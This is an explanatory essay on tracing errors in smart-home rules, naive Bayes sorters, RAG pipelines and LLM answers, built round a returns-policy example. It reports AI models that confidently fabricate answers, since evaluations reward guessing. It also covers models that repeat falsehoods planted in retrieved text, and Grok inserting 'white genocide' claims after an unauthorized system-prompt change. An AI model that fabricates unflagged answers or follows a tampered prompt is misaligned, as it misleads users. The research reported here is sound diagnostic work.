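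In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) had 30 people watch devices misbehave in a simulated smart home and then try to correct the rules. The participants spent a total of 84 hours on five tasks. Ten of them had no help beyond the list of rules. In four of the tasks, at most two of these ten fully fixed the problem. Five did in the easiest task, which required only a change to the time in one rule. At most 12 of their 50 attempts succeeded, although some participants had programmed before.

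The most common difficulty was misunderstanding the words IF, WHILE and THEN, which happened in 21 of the 50 unaided attempts. All 21 failed. In this system, IF refers to an event that happens at one moment, and WHILE refers to a state that lasts. "IF brightness goes below level 3" therefore takes effect only at the moment the light drops below that level, but several people thought it applied for as long as the room stayed dark. Others added "WHILE the clock is 10pm" to a rule, expecting it to also run at 10pm. This almost disabled the rule, because the original event now had to happen at exactly 10pm.

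A tutorial had explained the difference between events and lasting conditions to everyone, so part of the trouble may have been that the everyday meanings of the words made the plain-English rules look easier to understand than they were. Zancanaro (2022) found that people understood rules better when the rules used WHEN for events and WHILE for lasting conditions instead of IF for both.

Other failures happened because participants did not know what the system could do. In one task, a rule opened a blind at night whenever the brightness dropped. Some participants tried to cancel this with a second rule that closed the blind at 10pm, but the first rule could still open it again later. The solution was to stop the first rule from running when it was dark outside. Four of the ten unaided participants never realised that the house had an outdoor light sensor, so they could not have thought of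 this solution.

Participants with programming experience did slightly better overall. But in one task, seven participants, six of whom had programmed before, gave up because they were determined to use a loop (an instruction to repeat something). The system did not support loops, and a simple rule would have worked.

### Broken rules and missing rules

People fix faulty rules much more often when they are told beforehand that there is a fault and get some help locating it. McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, gave 273 smart-home users short written scenarios and asked them to imagine that a tool had found a problem. When the cause was a single bad rule, between 48 and 89 per cent fixed it, depending on the scenario and the information the tool gave. Written scenarios are also simpler than the simulated house in the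 earlier study, so the help probably explains only part of the difference in success rates.

Participants had more trouble in some scenarios when the solution was to write a missing rule. The researchers gave people one of three kinds of information, with these success rates:

| Information | Temperature scenario | Window scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A rule is missing | 62% | 19% |
| A rule is missing, and the state of the home when it is needed | 73% | 50% |
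| A full record of the events leading up to that state | 57% | 20% |

The full record led people to the same state of the home, but they did no better with it than when they knew only that a rule was missing. They apparently could not pick out the part that mattered. TEIRESIAS avoided this problem by asking the expert which category was right and then showing only the rules that could have led to it. A program can usefully search a complete record for the user, who may find it too much to search alone.

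People also misjudge whether they understand how rules interact. In another task, the researchers described a *chain*, in which one rule sets off another, and asked participants which of four sets of rules was an example. Fifty-eight per cent rated chains easy or very easy to understand, but only 37 per cent chose correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. MYCIN's conclusions depended on chains of rules, so an ordinary user might have found its explanations clear and still missed the fault.

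### Letting a program propose the repair

People find it easier to say what went wrong than which rule caused it, so several groups have built tools to help them find the rule. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) presents EUDebug, which warns users of possible problems and lets them simulate their rules one step at a time. In an exploratory study with 15 people, EUDebug helped participants identify and understand problems that are hard to discover on existing platforms.

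Zhang, Zhou and colleagues went further and built tools that write the repairs. In one, the user finds the blind on a timeline and marks the moment when it should not have opened. The tool then generates rule changes that would have prevented this, shows what each would have done in the past, and lets the user choose between them. A second tool infers the moment from the user's behaviour, such as closing a blind just after it opens.

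Ten people used each tool. Those who marked the timeline did significantly better than the unaided group in three of the five tasks, and those with the second tool did so in one task. The tools helped most when people misunderstood the words IF, WHILE or THEN. These people fixed the problem in 14 of 23 attempts with the timeline, 12 of 20 with the second tool and none of 21 without a tool.

These repairs involved little diagnosis, and their success depended on people recognising a correct one. In the task with the blind, both tools generated the right change, but only 50 to 60 per cent of participants selected it. One woman rejected a correct repair because she thought an extra WHILE condition would make the rule run more often. People also misread rules far more often when the program had written them, in 28 and 18 of 50 attempts with the two tools, compared with one of 50 when they worked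 unaided.

Participants gave all three set-ups almost the same usability score, between 72 and 75 out of 100, even though one had led to far more successful repairs.

### The missing condition in the returns policy

The headphones customer has less power than any of these people. Suppose the shop's help system uses rules, and she can click "why?" beside the 30-day answer. The system then shows her the rule that gives 30 days for electronic items with a receipt. She remembers that the shop refused her sister's return of a sale item, so she concludes that the rule should also require that the item was not discounted.

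Her diagnosis may well be correct, and she reached it much more directly than she could have from a ranked list of pages. But she cannot edit the rule, so she can only report the problem to the shop and, to be safe, return the headphones within 14 days.

She may also have missed something, because "why?" shows only the rule that succeeded. To find out about rules that failed, she would have to ask why the answer was not 14 days. The reply could reveal any of several faults:

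| Why not 14 days? | What went wrong | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| No rule gives 14 days | A rule is missing | The shop |
| A rule gives 14 days for discounted goods, but the system has the headphones down as full price | A fact is wrong | The customer, if she can change her answers |
| A rule gives 14 days for discounted goods, but only for clothing | A condition is too narrow | The shop |
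| Both rules applied, and the program kept the 30-day result | The inference engine chose badly | The shop's developers |

The customer can repair only the second fault herself. It is the equivalent of MYCIN's "You said so", and it is easy to catch if the system shows users which facts it relied on. The fourth would be the hardest to diagnose, because each rule looks reasonable on its own and the mistake lies in how the program chose between them. Davis assumed that faults of this kind would not occur, and the customer would have no way to check whether one had.

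### Correcting what a program has learned

Nobody writes the rules of a program that learns from examples, so a user may have none to read and correct. Users can still inspect some learned programs, such as EluciDebug, the email sorter that let people mark "hockey" as the reason for moving a message.

It uses a method called *naive Bayes*, which estimates how probable it is that a message d belongs in a folder c:

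Pr(c | d) = Pr(c) × Π Pr(w | c)^f(w, d) / Pr(d)

Pr(w | c) = (1 + F(w, c)) / (N + F(c))

Pr(c) is the share of all sorted messages that are in the folder. f(w, d) is how many times the word w occurs in the new message, and F(w, c) is how many times it occurs in the folder. F(c) is the total number of words in the folder, and N is the number of different words across all folders. Π means the program multiplies the results for all the words. Pr(d) is the same for every folder, so it does not affect which folder the program chooses.

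Say a user has a hockey folder and a baseball folder with equal numbers of messages. Each folder contains 150 words, and the two together use 50 different words. "Stanley" occurs nine times in the hockey folder, because of the Stanley Cup, and never in the baseball folder. "Tiger" occurs once in the hockey folder and three times in the baseball folder.

| | Hockey | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Pr("stanley" \| folder) | 10/200 = 0.05 | 1/200 = 0.005 |
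| Pr("tiger" \| folder) | 2/200 = 0.01 | 4/200 = 0.02 |
| Product | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

A new message about a baseball player called Stanley, who has joined the Detroit Tigers, contains each word once. The hockey product is five times the baseball product, so the program gives hockey a probability of 83 per cent and files the message in the wrong folder.

EluciDebug displays the words that influenced this decision, with "stanley" in large type in the hockey folder's colour and "tiger" in smaller type in the baseball folder's colour. A bar chart beneath them shows the number of messages in each folder, which also affects the result. The user can see that "stanley" caused the error. If she removes it from the words that the program uses, the probability of baseball rises to about two-thirds, and the message moves to the right folder. But the program then loses its best clue to messages about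 the Stanley Cup. Adding the player's surname as a baseball word would be safer.

Kulesza and colleagues expected that people would sometimes make the program worse, and recommended letting users undo any change and see its effects immediately. They also drew on Lim and Dey's list of the kinds of explanation users may need, which includes why a program made a prediction, what information it had, how certain the prediction was, and what the program would do if something were different.

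In their experiment, people who used EluciDebug understood the program 52 per cent better than people who used a conventional version without explanations, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. This is strong evidence that people without access to code can diagnose and repair a learned program when its workings are simple enough to display. The experiment does not separate the benefit of seeing the words from that of editing them, because EluciDebug offered both. Editing may well have been important, since merely seeing the added words did not reduce the number of rounds people needed in Koenemann and Belkin's search experiment.

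EluciDebug's designers chose naive Bayes because they could show users almost every part of the calculation, and they had the program consider only a selection of words to keep the list manageable. The program therefore ignores any evidence in the other words. Kulesza and colleagues note that an explanation would be less complete if it displayed only ten of 10,000 words, and less sound if it described a neural network as a simple set of decisions. LLMs are neural networks, so EluciDebug's success does not carry over to them.

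### Specifications written by an LLM

An LLM can provide something like a readable rule by writing a short specification of what the user wants. An ordinary program then follows the specification to produce the result.

In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied questions about business data, such as what would happen to the number of departing customers if complaints fell by half. They collected 405 questions and recorded what each was meant to find out. When they had three LLMs turn a sample of the questions directly into interactive charts, 17 to 45 per cent of the charts did not work, depending on the model. Many of the others looked fine but answered a different question. They left out or misstated the original question's objective in up to 77.5 per cent of the relevant cases,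 and its constraints in up to 58.2 per cent. The only way to notice these errors was to read the code line by line.

In the alternative design, the LLM first fills in a specification with named properties, such as the objective, the constraints and the *scope*, which is the part of the data to use. A second program then builds the charts from this specification. About 52 per cent of the specifications were correct at the first attempt. Because each error belonged to a particular property, the researchers could target common types of error, and repairing these raised the figure to about 80 per cent.

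If a user asks about customers in France and the specification's scope is "all customers", anyone who reads the specification can see both the mistake and the correction. The specification also accurately describes the calculation, because the second program builds the charts from it. It does not show why the LLM left out France, but the user doesn't need to know this to fix the answer.

It is less clear that ordinary users would find such errors. The researchers themselves checked the specifications against references written by people, and one in five specifications was still wrong after the repairs. In the smart-home studies, people often misread single-line rules, and misread them more when a program had written them. A specification with plainly labelled properties may be easier to read than a rule with IF and WHILE, but that needs testing.

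For the headphones customer, this design could help with the one kind of fault she could fix herself. An LLM might translate her question into "item: headphones; price paid: full price; wanted: return period" and show her this specification before the system applied the shop's rules. She would probably notice "full price" and change it to "sale". She would then get the right answer, 14 days, provided the shop had a rule for discounted goods. Without that rule, the answer would still be 30 days, however carefully she checked the specification.

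## Which step of a retrieval-augmented answer failed, and can the user see it?

Few shops would write a rule for every item in their returns policy, because it is easier to load the existing help pages into a RAG system, which searches them and has an LLM write the answer. A wrong answer can come from a failure at any of about eight steps in this system, and the customer sees the results of only the last two.

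### From question to answer

A customer types, "How long do I have to return the headphones I bought in the sale?" Many systems first rewrite a question like this as a search query. If the rewriter, often another LLM, produces "headphones return period", every later step works from a query that omits the sale.

The query goes to a *document store*, the collection of pages the shop has loaded. The store may lack the "Clearance terms" page with the 14-day rule, or hold last year's version of it.

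Software has already split the pages into passages, and a passage can lose its meaning when it is separated from the text around it. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a system like those companies use and collected its mistakes in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. One question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The best passage explained that "the country" faces the Pacific, where 60 per cent of the world's typhoons form. Because the passage did not name the Philippines, the retrieval program gave it a low score, and the LLM wrote a vague answer about location and climate. The same could happen with the clearance terms if the heading ended up in one passage and the next began "You may return these items within 14 days".

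The retriever commonly scores a passage by the *cosine similarity* between the query's list of numbers, q, and the passage's, p:

similarity(q, p) = Σ qᵢpᵢ / (√Σqᵢ² × √Σpᵢ²)

The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the two texts should be in meaning. Some systems combine this score with BM25. Many then use a *reranker*, a slower model that compares the query with each of the best passages again and reorders them. In another of Leung and colleagues' examples, the retriever found a passage about a man's eight-year prison sentence, but the reranker placed it too low to reach the LLM, which answered that a man with a four-year sentence had the longer term.

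An LLM can take in a limited amount of text, so the software gives it only the top few passages. The LLM may add links as it writes the answer, or a separate program may match sentences to sources afterwards.

| Step | Typical failure | What the user sees | What only the developer sees | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the query | The rewriter drops "in the sale" | Usually nothing, though some assistants show their search terms | The rewritten query | Ask again in a short question that mentions the sale |
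| Document store | The shop never loaded the clearance terms, or loaded an old version | Nothing, or an old date on a linked page | The list of files and their dates | Look on the shop's website and report the gap |
| Splitting into passages | The 14-day sentence loses its heading | Nothing | The passages as stored | Very little, except read the full page if she can find it |
| Retrieval | The clearance passage scores too low | A list of sources without it | The score and rank of every passage | Try another word, such as "clearance" |
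| Reranking | The clearance passage drops from third place to ninth | A list of sources without it | The order before and after | Ask a narrower question |
| Fitting passages into the input | The software runs out of room and cuts the clearance passage | Usually nothing | The exact text that the LLM received | Ask one thing at a time, in a new chat |
| Writing the answer | The LLM overlooks or misreads the clearance passage | Sometimes a listed source that contradicts the answer | The passage in the input, beside an answer that ignores it | Open all the listed sources and quote the right one back |
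| Attaching citations | A link leads to a page that does not give the stated period | The mismatch, if she opens the link | How the software matched the sentence to the page | Look for the claim on the linked page |

Most failures seem to happen before the LLM writes anything. Leung and colleagues checked 377 wrong answers by hand and traced each to the earliest step that had gone wrong: 77 to splitting the text, 161 to retrieval, 46 to reranking and only 93, about a quarter, to the LLM. They had not tuned their system for these documents, and they left out faults in the documents themselves, so the shares would be different at a real shop. But when they split the text by sentence and passed on more passages, neither of which a customer can do, the number of wrong answers counted by an automatic checker fell from 832 to 534, with no change to the writing step.

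### One wrong answer, two causes

Suppose the shop's system passes the five highest-ranked passages to the LLM. The clearance passage has lost its heading, scores 0.58 and ranks seventh, so it is left out. The LLM receives the general returns page and four passages about receipts, delivery and warranties. It writes, "You have 30 days to return your headphones," with a link to the general returns page. This is a *supported citation*, meaning that the answer matches the cited source. The answer is reasonable given the text the LLM received.

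The shop then fixes how it splits text into passages. The clearance passage now keeps its heading, scores 0.74 and ranks second, so the LLM receives it along with the general page. The LLM does not use the passage and writes the same sentence with the same link.

| | The retriever missed the passage | The LLM ignored the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the clearance passage | 7th | 2nd |
| Did the LLM receive it? | No | Yes |
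| Answer | 30 days | 30 days |
| Link | General returns page | General returns page |
| Does the linked page give 30 days? | Yes | Yes |
| What the shop should change | Splitting or retrieval | The instructions to the LLM, or the LLM itself |

A developer can tell these cases apart by reading the log, or by adding the clearance passage to the LLM's input and running it again. If the retriever had missed the passage, the answer will probably change to 14 days, but if the LLM already had it, adding it again won't change the answer.

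The customer cannot run such a test. She could ask whether a different period applies to clearance items, and she might well get the right answer, 14 days. But she would not know which step had failed the first time, because the word "clearance" could have helped the retriever find the passage or led the LLM to use a passage it already had.

Checking the link won't help her either, since the page does give 30 days. The shop could list every passage that the LLM received, including those it did not cite. If the LLM had ignored the clearance terms, she would then see their title and could open them. If the retriever had missed them, she would see five relevant-looking titles and nothing to suggest that one was missing, unless she already knew that the shop had separate terms for clearance goods. With keyword search she could have scrolled further down the results, but an assistant's list usually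 includes only the sources it used.

### Did the system fetch enough to answer?

A system could check whether the text it fetched is sufficient before it answers. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient context for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

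Software can apply this definition to a live question because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model agreed with human judgements on 93 per cent of 115 difficult test cases.

The check would not reliably catch the headphones error, though, because it can detect missing text only when the retrieved text hints at it. The definition allows the text to contain a wrong answer. If the general returns page gives 30 days, "30 days" is a plausible answer and the text counts as sufficient, even though the retriever missed the exception. If the page gives 30 days "for most goods", a careful checker might call the text inconclusive.

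*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found a similar blind spot in small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion weights. Models that reliably declined to answer when the evidence was missing, as instructed, answered in up to 74 per cent of cases when given a fluent passage with a wrong name planted in it. They repeated the planted name in 63 per cent of those answers. Larger models may do better.

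Joren and colleagues used their check to sort the mistakes of several 2024 models. The models sometimes answered wrongly even with sufficient text, so better retrieval alone would not have prevented every mistake. Without sufficient text, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. But a right answer is weak evidence that the retrieval worked, because the leading models were also right in 35 to 62 per cent of the cases without sufficient text. This was partly because they had learned the answer in training and partly because some questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, are easy to guess.

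Newer models still have trouble saying that they lack the information to answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on the video game *Minecraft*. It gave them a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025 and asked 300 questions about things that the wiki covered only later, such as how many armour points copper horse armour provides (the answer is 4). One model replied that the text listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Another said that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and so provided 0 points. A third, working without the wiki, made up a figure of 8.

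The reply that listed the four materials is the most useful for diagnosis, because it shows the player what the system found and therefore what it lacked. A player who is holding the item can easily reject the claim that it doesn't exist, but that claim doesn't reveal that the wiki copy was out of date.

A single search made models more likely to say "I don't know" when they lacked the answer in 38 of 40 set-ups. Letting them search up to two more times made them less likely to say so in 30 of the 40, and raised accuracy on answerable questions only from 68.5 to 69.3 per cent. On these results, running several searches makes an honest "I don't know" less likely than running one, though a customer who watches the assistant do so may take it as a sign of care.

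Commercial products differ widely in how often they answer a question when their documents don't contain the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026), a study by CustomGPT.ai, compared the company's own RAG product with products from OpenAI and Google. All three used the same 1,000 documents, which turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the 1,000 questions. Each product received those 18 questions three times. Google's answered in 53 of the 54 trials, OpenAI's in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9. CustomGPT.ai has an interest in this result, and 18 questions is a small sample. However, its rivals had an advantage, because only their instructions explained how to decline.

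Google's product gave 53 answers, presumably from what the model had learned in training, and 33 were right. Users would have no reason to doubt those 33, but the same way of answering produced the 20 wrong ones. Training would supply the right answer far less often for questions about a shop's private policies.

Real questions can also be only partly answerable. A customer might ask how long she has to return an item and who pays the postage, when the retrieved text covers only one of these. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that earlier tests score one answer per question, although a good reply here would answer one part and decline to answer the other.

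### When the fetched text and the training disagree

Several kinds of conflict may explain why the LLM wrote "30 days" despite having the clearance passage. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of *knowledge conflict*. The fetched text can contradict what the model learned in training, the fetched passages can contradict each other, and the training itself can be inconsistent, so that the model's answer changes with the wording of the question. The headphones case could involve all three, since the general page and the clearance terms give different periods, and the training text probably included many shops with a 30-day policy and some with other periods.

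Studies have reached very different conclusions about whether models follow their training or the retrieved text when the two conflict. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another in a passage, and models still gave the answer from their training 47 per cent of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) wrote fluent passages supporting a wrong answer, and models followed them 96 per cent of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which collects the contradictory results, attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. The amount of evidence also matters, since models given 50 to 100 passages relied on their training in less than 3.6 per cent of cases.

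Recent models sometimes rely too much on the text they retrieve and sometimes too much on their training. According to *Three Regimes*, GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it should have answered from its training fell from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent when it received plausible text that contradicted the right answer. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a test on 47 scientific questions, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 received a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages and relied too much on their training. GPT-5.5 was good at identifying the relevant documents, but the details in its answers typically came from elsewhere. A reader would see the right document beside an answer that did not depend on it. Checking whether a citation shows what the answer was based on requires separate tests.

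Return policies may be an especially difficult subject because shops change them. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that fetched text is less likely to change a model's answer when the fact changes over time or is disputed. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted the effect better than its popularity did. If the same holds for shop policies, models will be least likely to use the fetched text where their training is most likely to be out of date.

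Even access to the model's inner workings does not reliably show whether an answer came from the fetched text or from training. Researchers had identified *attention heads*, components that control which parts of the text the model draws on, that seemed to favour one or the other. *Memory vs. Context?* describes later work in which these heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict between the two sources. A customer who sees only "30 days" cannot tell which source had more influence.

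### How outsiders traced the glue on the pizza

People without access to the logs have sometimes found the source of an error. In May 2024, Google extended AI Overviews, which puts a written answer above the search results, to everyone in the United States. One overview suggested adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* and The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* both traced the advice to an 11-year-old Reddit comment. Fortune (2024) described the comment as seemingly a joke.

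This was possible because anyone could tell that the advice was wrong, hardly any other page recommended glue, and the overview stayed close to the comment's wording. The comment was also still public and could be found by searching. None of this applies to the headphones answer. "30 days" sounds sensible and appears on many pages, and the answer never mentioned the document that would have corrected it.

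Even in the glue case, outsiders had identified the source document but not the step that failed. They could not rule out that the model had learned the joke in training, and they had no way to remove the comment and run the search again. Google supplied the missing evidence in *AI Overviews*, a post on its blog, which explained that the product draws on web results and that some overviews had featured sarcastic forum posts, with the glue as an example. Another overview answered "How many rocks should I eat?" from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The retriever had found a page on the topic and, as Google noted, the overview had linked to it faithfully, but no step had detected the satire.

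Google also controlled the repairs. It limited satire and user-generated content, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query. These changes did not end the problem immediately, since Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, still described glue on pizza as a persistent recommendation on 12 June.

By 2026, Google's AI overviews relied much less on forums than its ordinary search results did. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April and collected 7,583 overviews. Social media, video sites and forums made up 14.2 per cent of the links in overviews and 49.9 per cent of those on the first page of results. Reddit accounted for 0.87 per cent of the links in overviews.

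The errors that remain are harder to trace than the glue. Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the full text of the linked pages:

| Claims in AI Overviews | Share |
|---|---|
| The linked pages support the claim | 89.0% |
| No linked page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A linked page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The linked pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

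A reader who opens the links can catch a claim that contradicts a linked page, but she can't use them to trace a claim that no linked page mentions. Some of these untraceable claims may have come from social media pages, which the researchers did not collect. Even if those pages supported every claim that might have come from them, about 5.3 per cent of claims would remain unsupported. Ordinary search results only partly substitute for the links, because nearly 30 per cent of the sites that overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results.

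*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test with worse results, which the AI company Oumi ran for the *New York Times*. Of 1,609 overviews on difficult factual questions, 91 per cent gave the right answer, but only 39 per cent were both right and fully supported by their links. Oumi compared claims only with the fragments of text that the links pointed to, whereas Xu and colleagues read whole pages. This difference probably explains part of the gap between their results. The Decoder reports that Google said the study has "serious holes".

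Webb concedes that outsiders cannot know what text Google's model received. The model may have used other parts of the linked pages, or sources that Google never displayed. An unsupported claim could therefore be an invention, something the model learned in training, or an accurate report of a hidden page. Each would need a different fix, and outsiders cannot tell which one occurred. Someone harmed by such a claim may have to go to court, as happened in Germany, where a court held Google liable for false overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

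### What developers can see, and what users would need

Developers have the logs, and several groups have built tools to sort failures for them. Leung and colleagues' tool works backwards from the answer, first checking whether the LLM received enough of the relevant passages. If it did, the tool attributes the failure to the LLM. If not, the tool checks whether the reranker dropped passages that the retriever had found. If it didn't, the tool looks for the question's key ideas in the passages from the correct document. It attributes the failure to the retriever if the ideas are there, and to how the document was split into passages if they are missing.

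The tool chose the same step as the human annotators in only 57.8 per cent of cases. It attributed 40 of the 161 errors that the annotators had traced to retrieval to the LLM instead. The tool had the correct answer and the correct documents, which a customer does not have. An assistant that relied on such a diagnosis to tell users "this was a retrieval error" would often mislead them.

*Doctor-RAG* (2026) separates searches for the wrong thing, good searches that failed to find the evidence, faulty reasoning from good evidence, and right answers in the wrong format, then repairs the earliest part that failed. In *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025), an LLM writes a criticism of each answer, and the tool groups the criticisms into recurring problems, such as "omission of necessary details or steps". The shop would learn from this that its assistant often leaves out exceptions, but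 both headphones failures would be in the same group. Twelve AI practitioners and researchers, but no ordinary users, tried CLEAR. They found it useful, though some thought the problems it listed were too vague.

A version for customers could let her ask, "Why didn't you use the clearance terms?" and answer from the log, without having to name the faulty step. The reply might be that the page is not in the collection, that it ranked seventh and the system used only five passages, or that the LLM received it and did not cite it. Like MYCIN's answers to HOW, these replies would accurately report what the system did, and she could use them to decide whether to reword her question or contact the shop. A short reply to a specific question would probably help her more than the whole log, since a full record of events did not help people find missing smart-home rules.

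But she can ask about the clearance terms only if she knows they exist. To help a customer who doesn't, the system would have to look for exceptions itself, for instance by running a second search for terms that apply to discounted goods. It could also list the passages that ranked just below the cutoff. If it found two return periods, it could show both rather than have the LLM choose one. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) proposes an interpretable way to resolve conflicts between retrieved text and training, but the customer needs something much simpler: "Our returns page gives 30 days. Our clearance terms give 14. Did you buy the headphones at a reduced price?"

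## Can anyone trace an error when the model answers from its training?

When the shop's RAG system got the headphones question wrong, a developer could open the log and see which passages the LLM had received. Suppose the customer instead asks a general-purpose assistant with web search turned off, and it also answers "30 days". There are no retrieved passages to check, and the model's weights contain no entry for the shop that anyone could look up and correct.

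### Where "30 days" comes from

An LLM learns by predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in its training text. The training software adjusts the weights to make the token that really came next more probable. Over the whole text, it tries to minimise

loss = −Σ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t. As Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, point out, every term rewards agreement with the training text and none refers to truth.

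Suppose a customer's shop accepts returns for 14 days. The training text has 100 sentences about how long shoppers have to return goods, but none is about this shop. Sixty give 30 days, 25 give 14 and 15 give 28. If each figure is one token, the total loss on these figures is lowest, at 94, when the model gives them probabilities of 60, 25 and 15 per cent. A model that gave 14 days a probability of 90 per cent and split the rest equally between the other two would be right about this shop, but its loss would be 227, so training would push it back towards 30 days.

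When the customer asks her question, the software draws the next token according to these probabilities. Six customers in ten would read "30 days", which is simply a common policy, and a quarter would read "14 days" and be right by luck.

MYCIN could cite Rule 27 for a conclusion because the rule existed as a separate item. An LLM has nothing equivalent, because each training passage slightly changes a great many weights and later passages change the same weights again. Individual neurons, the model's small computing units, are no easier to read. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) explains that a neuron typically performs many seemingly unrelated functions.

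### Six causes of the same answer

| Cause | How it could lead to "30 days" | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| False training text | An outdated blog post gives 30 days for the shop's sale goods | A correct page in the training text |
| Missing training text | The sale terms were never in the training text, so the model produces a common policy | The sale terms, in training or pasted into the question |
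| Rewarded guessing | Training favoured a definite answer over "I don't know" | Training that rewarded admitting ignorance |
| Ambiguous question | The customer did not name the shop or mention the sale | A fuller question |
| An earlier slip | The reply began "Since you paid full price", and the rest followed from that | A different opening |
| Chance | The model gave 14 days a probability of 70 per cent, but the software drew 30 | Another draw |

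The customer might read the same two words whatever the cause. Causes can also combine, as when the sale terms are missing from the training text and the model guesses.

A common way of scoring tests rewards guessing by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, and even a guess with a 1 per cent chance averages more than "I don't know". If the test deducted two points for a wrong answer, the 60 per cent guess would average −0.2, and "I don't know" would be the better reply. Sadi and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Kalai and colleagues that models keep making things up because evaluations reward guessing in this way.

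The wording of an answer often gives no sign that the answer is a guess. In a separate evaluation of five models, Sadi and colleagues found that 77.4 per cent of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. The models also got 65.5 per cent of questions on niche subjects wrong, compared with 43.3 per cent of general ones, and one shop's sale terms are a very niche subject.

### Does the first mistake cause the later ones?

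An LLM bases each token partly on those it has already written, so one error can lead to others. Sadi and colleagues tested whether correcting the first error prevents the rest. They asked three models 200 obscure factual questions and collected 111 answers that stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They cut each answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the right one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 per cent.

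The first error usually came from missing knowledge. When the researchers asked the questions again on their own, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly. Later errors also fell by about as much when the researchers inserted a different wrong fact as when they inserted the right one. In the 97 answers where they could compare the two directly, 45 per cent contained a later error after the right fact and 39 per cent after the new wrong one, a gap that could easily be chance. The drop after the right fact is therefore not good evidence that the models knew the truth and were led astray by one bad token.

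The researchers offer two explanations for why a second falsehood helped. Any replacement may stop the model from elaborating on its original claim, or some of the later claims may have been separate inventions that a new beginning makes less likely. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. It also used questions whose answers the models almost never knew, and 72 of the 111 answers came from one small model, so early errors may matter more on familiar subjects. Even so, an improved answer after a correction is weak evidence that the correction was true.

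### Inputs the customer never sees

The customer's question is only part of what the model receives. The system prompt might include an instruction to keep answers short, which would make a caveat about sale goods less likely. Some assistants save notes from past chats and add them to later ones, so a note that she "buys full-price electronics" could affect an answer months later. Some choose between models automatically, and a short question may go to a smaller model that stores fewer facts. The *serving software*, which runs the model on the company's computers and draws each token, can also have faults.

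Like retrieved passages, this hidden text can override what the model learned in training. In another experiment by Sadi and colleagues, small models read texts of up to 31 lines containing one false statement, such as the wrong capital of a country. All but the smallest of the models built on the standard LLM design repeated the falsehood at least 93 per cent of the time with the longest texts, even for facts they had answered correctly without the text. The researchers had told the models to answer only from the text, but system prompts and saved notes often carry similar authority.

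### The changed prompt behind Grok's replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot that answers questions publicly on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got a similar reply.

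Golbeck worked out the general cause without access to the system. She told the Associated Press (Newsday, 2025) that chatbot answers usually vary, but Grok kept making nearly identical points whatever the question. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response. She needed many replies to compare, which a customer in a private chat does not have.

The replies stopped within a few hours, so xAI, the company behind Grok, had probably found the changed prompt by then. But it ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and did not publish an explanation until late on 15 May, nearly two days after the change. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process. VentureBeat noted that xAI did not identify the person responsible or reveal exactly what had changed. Outsiders learned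 that the prompt was at fault, but they could not remove the instruction themselves to test the explanation.

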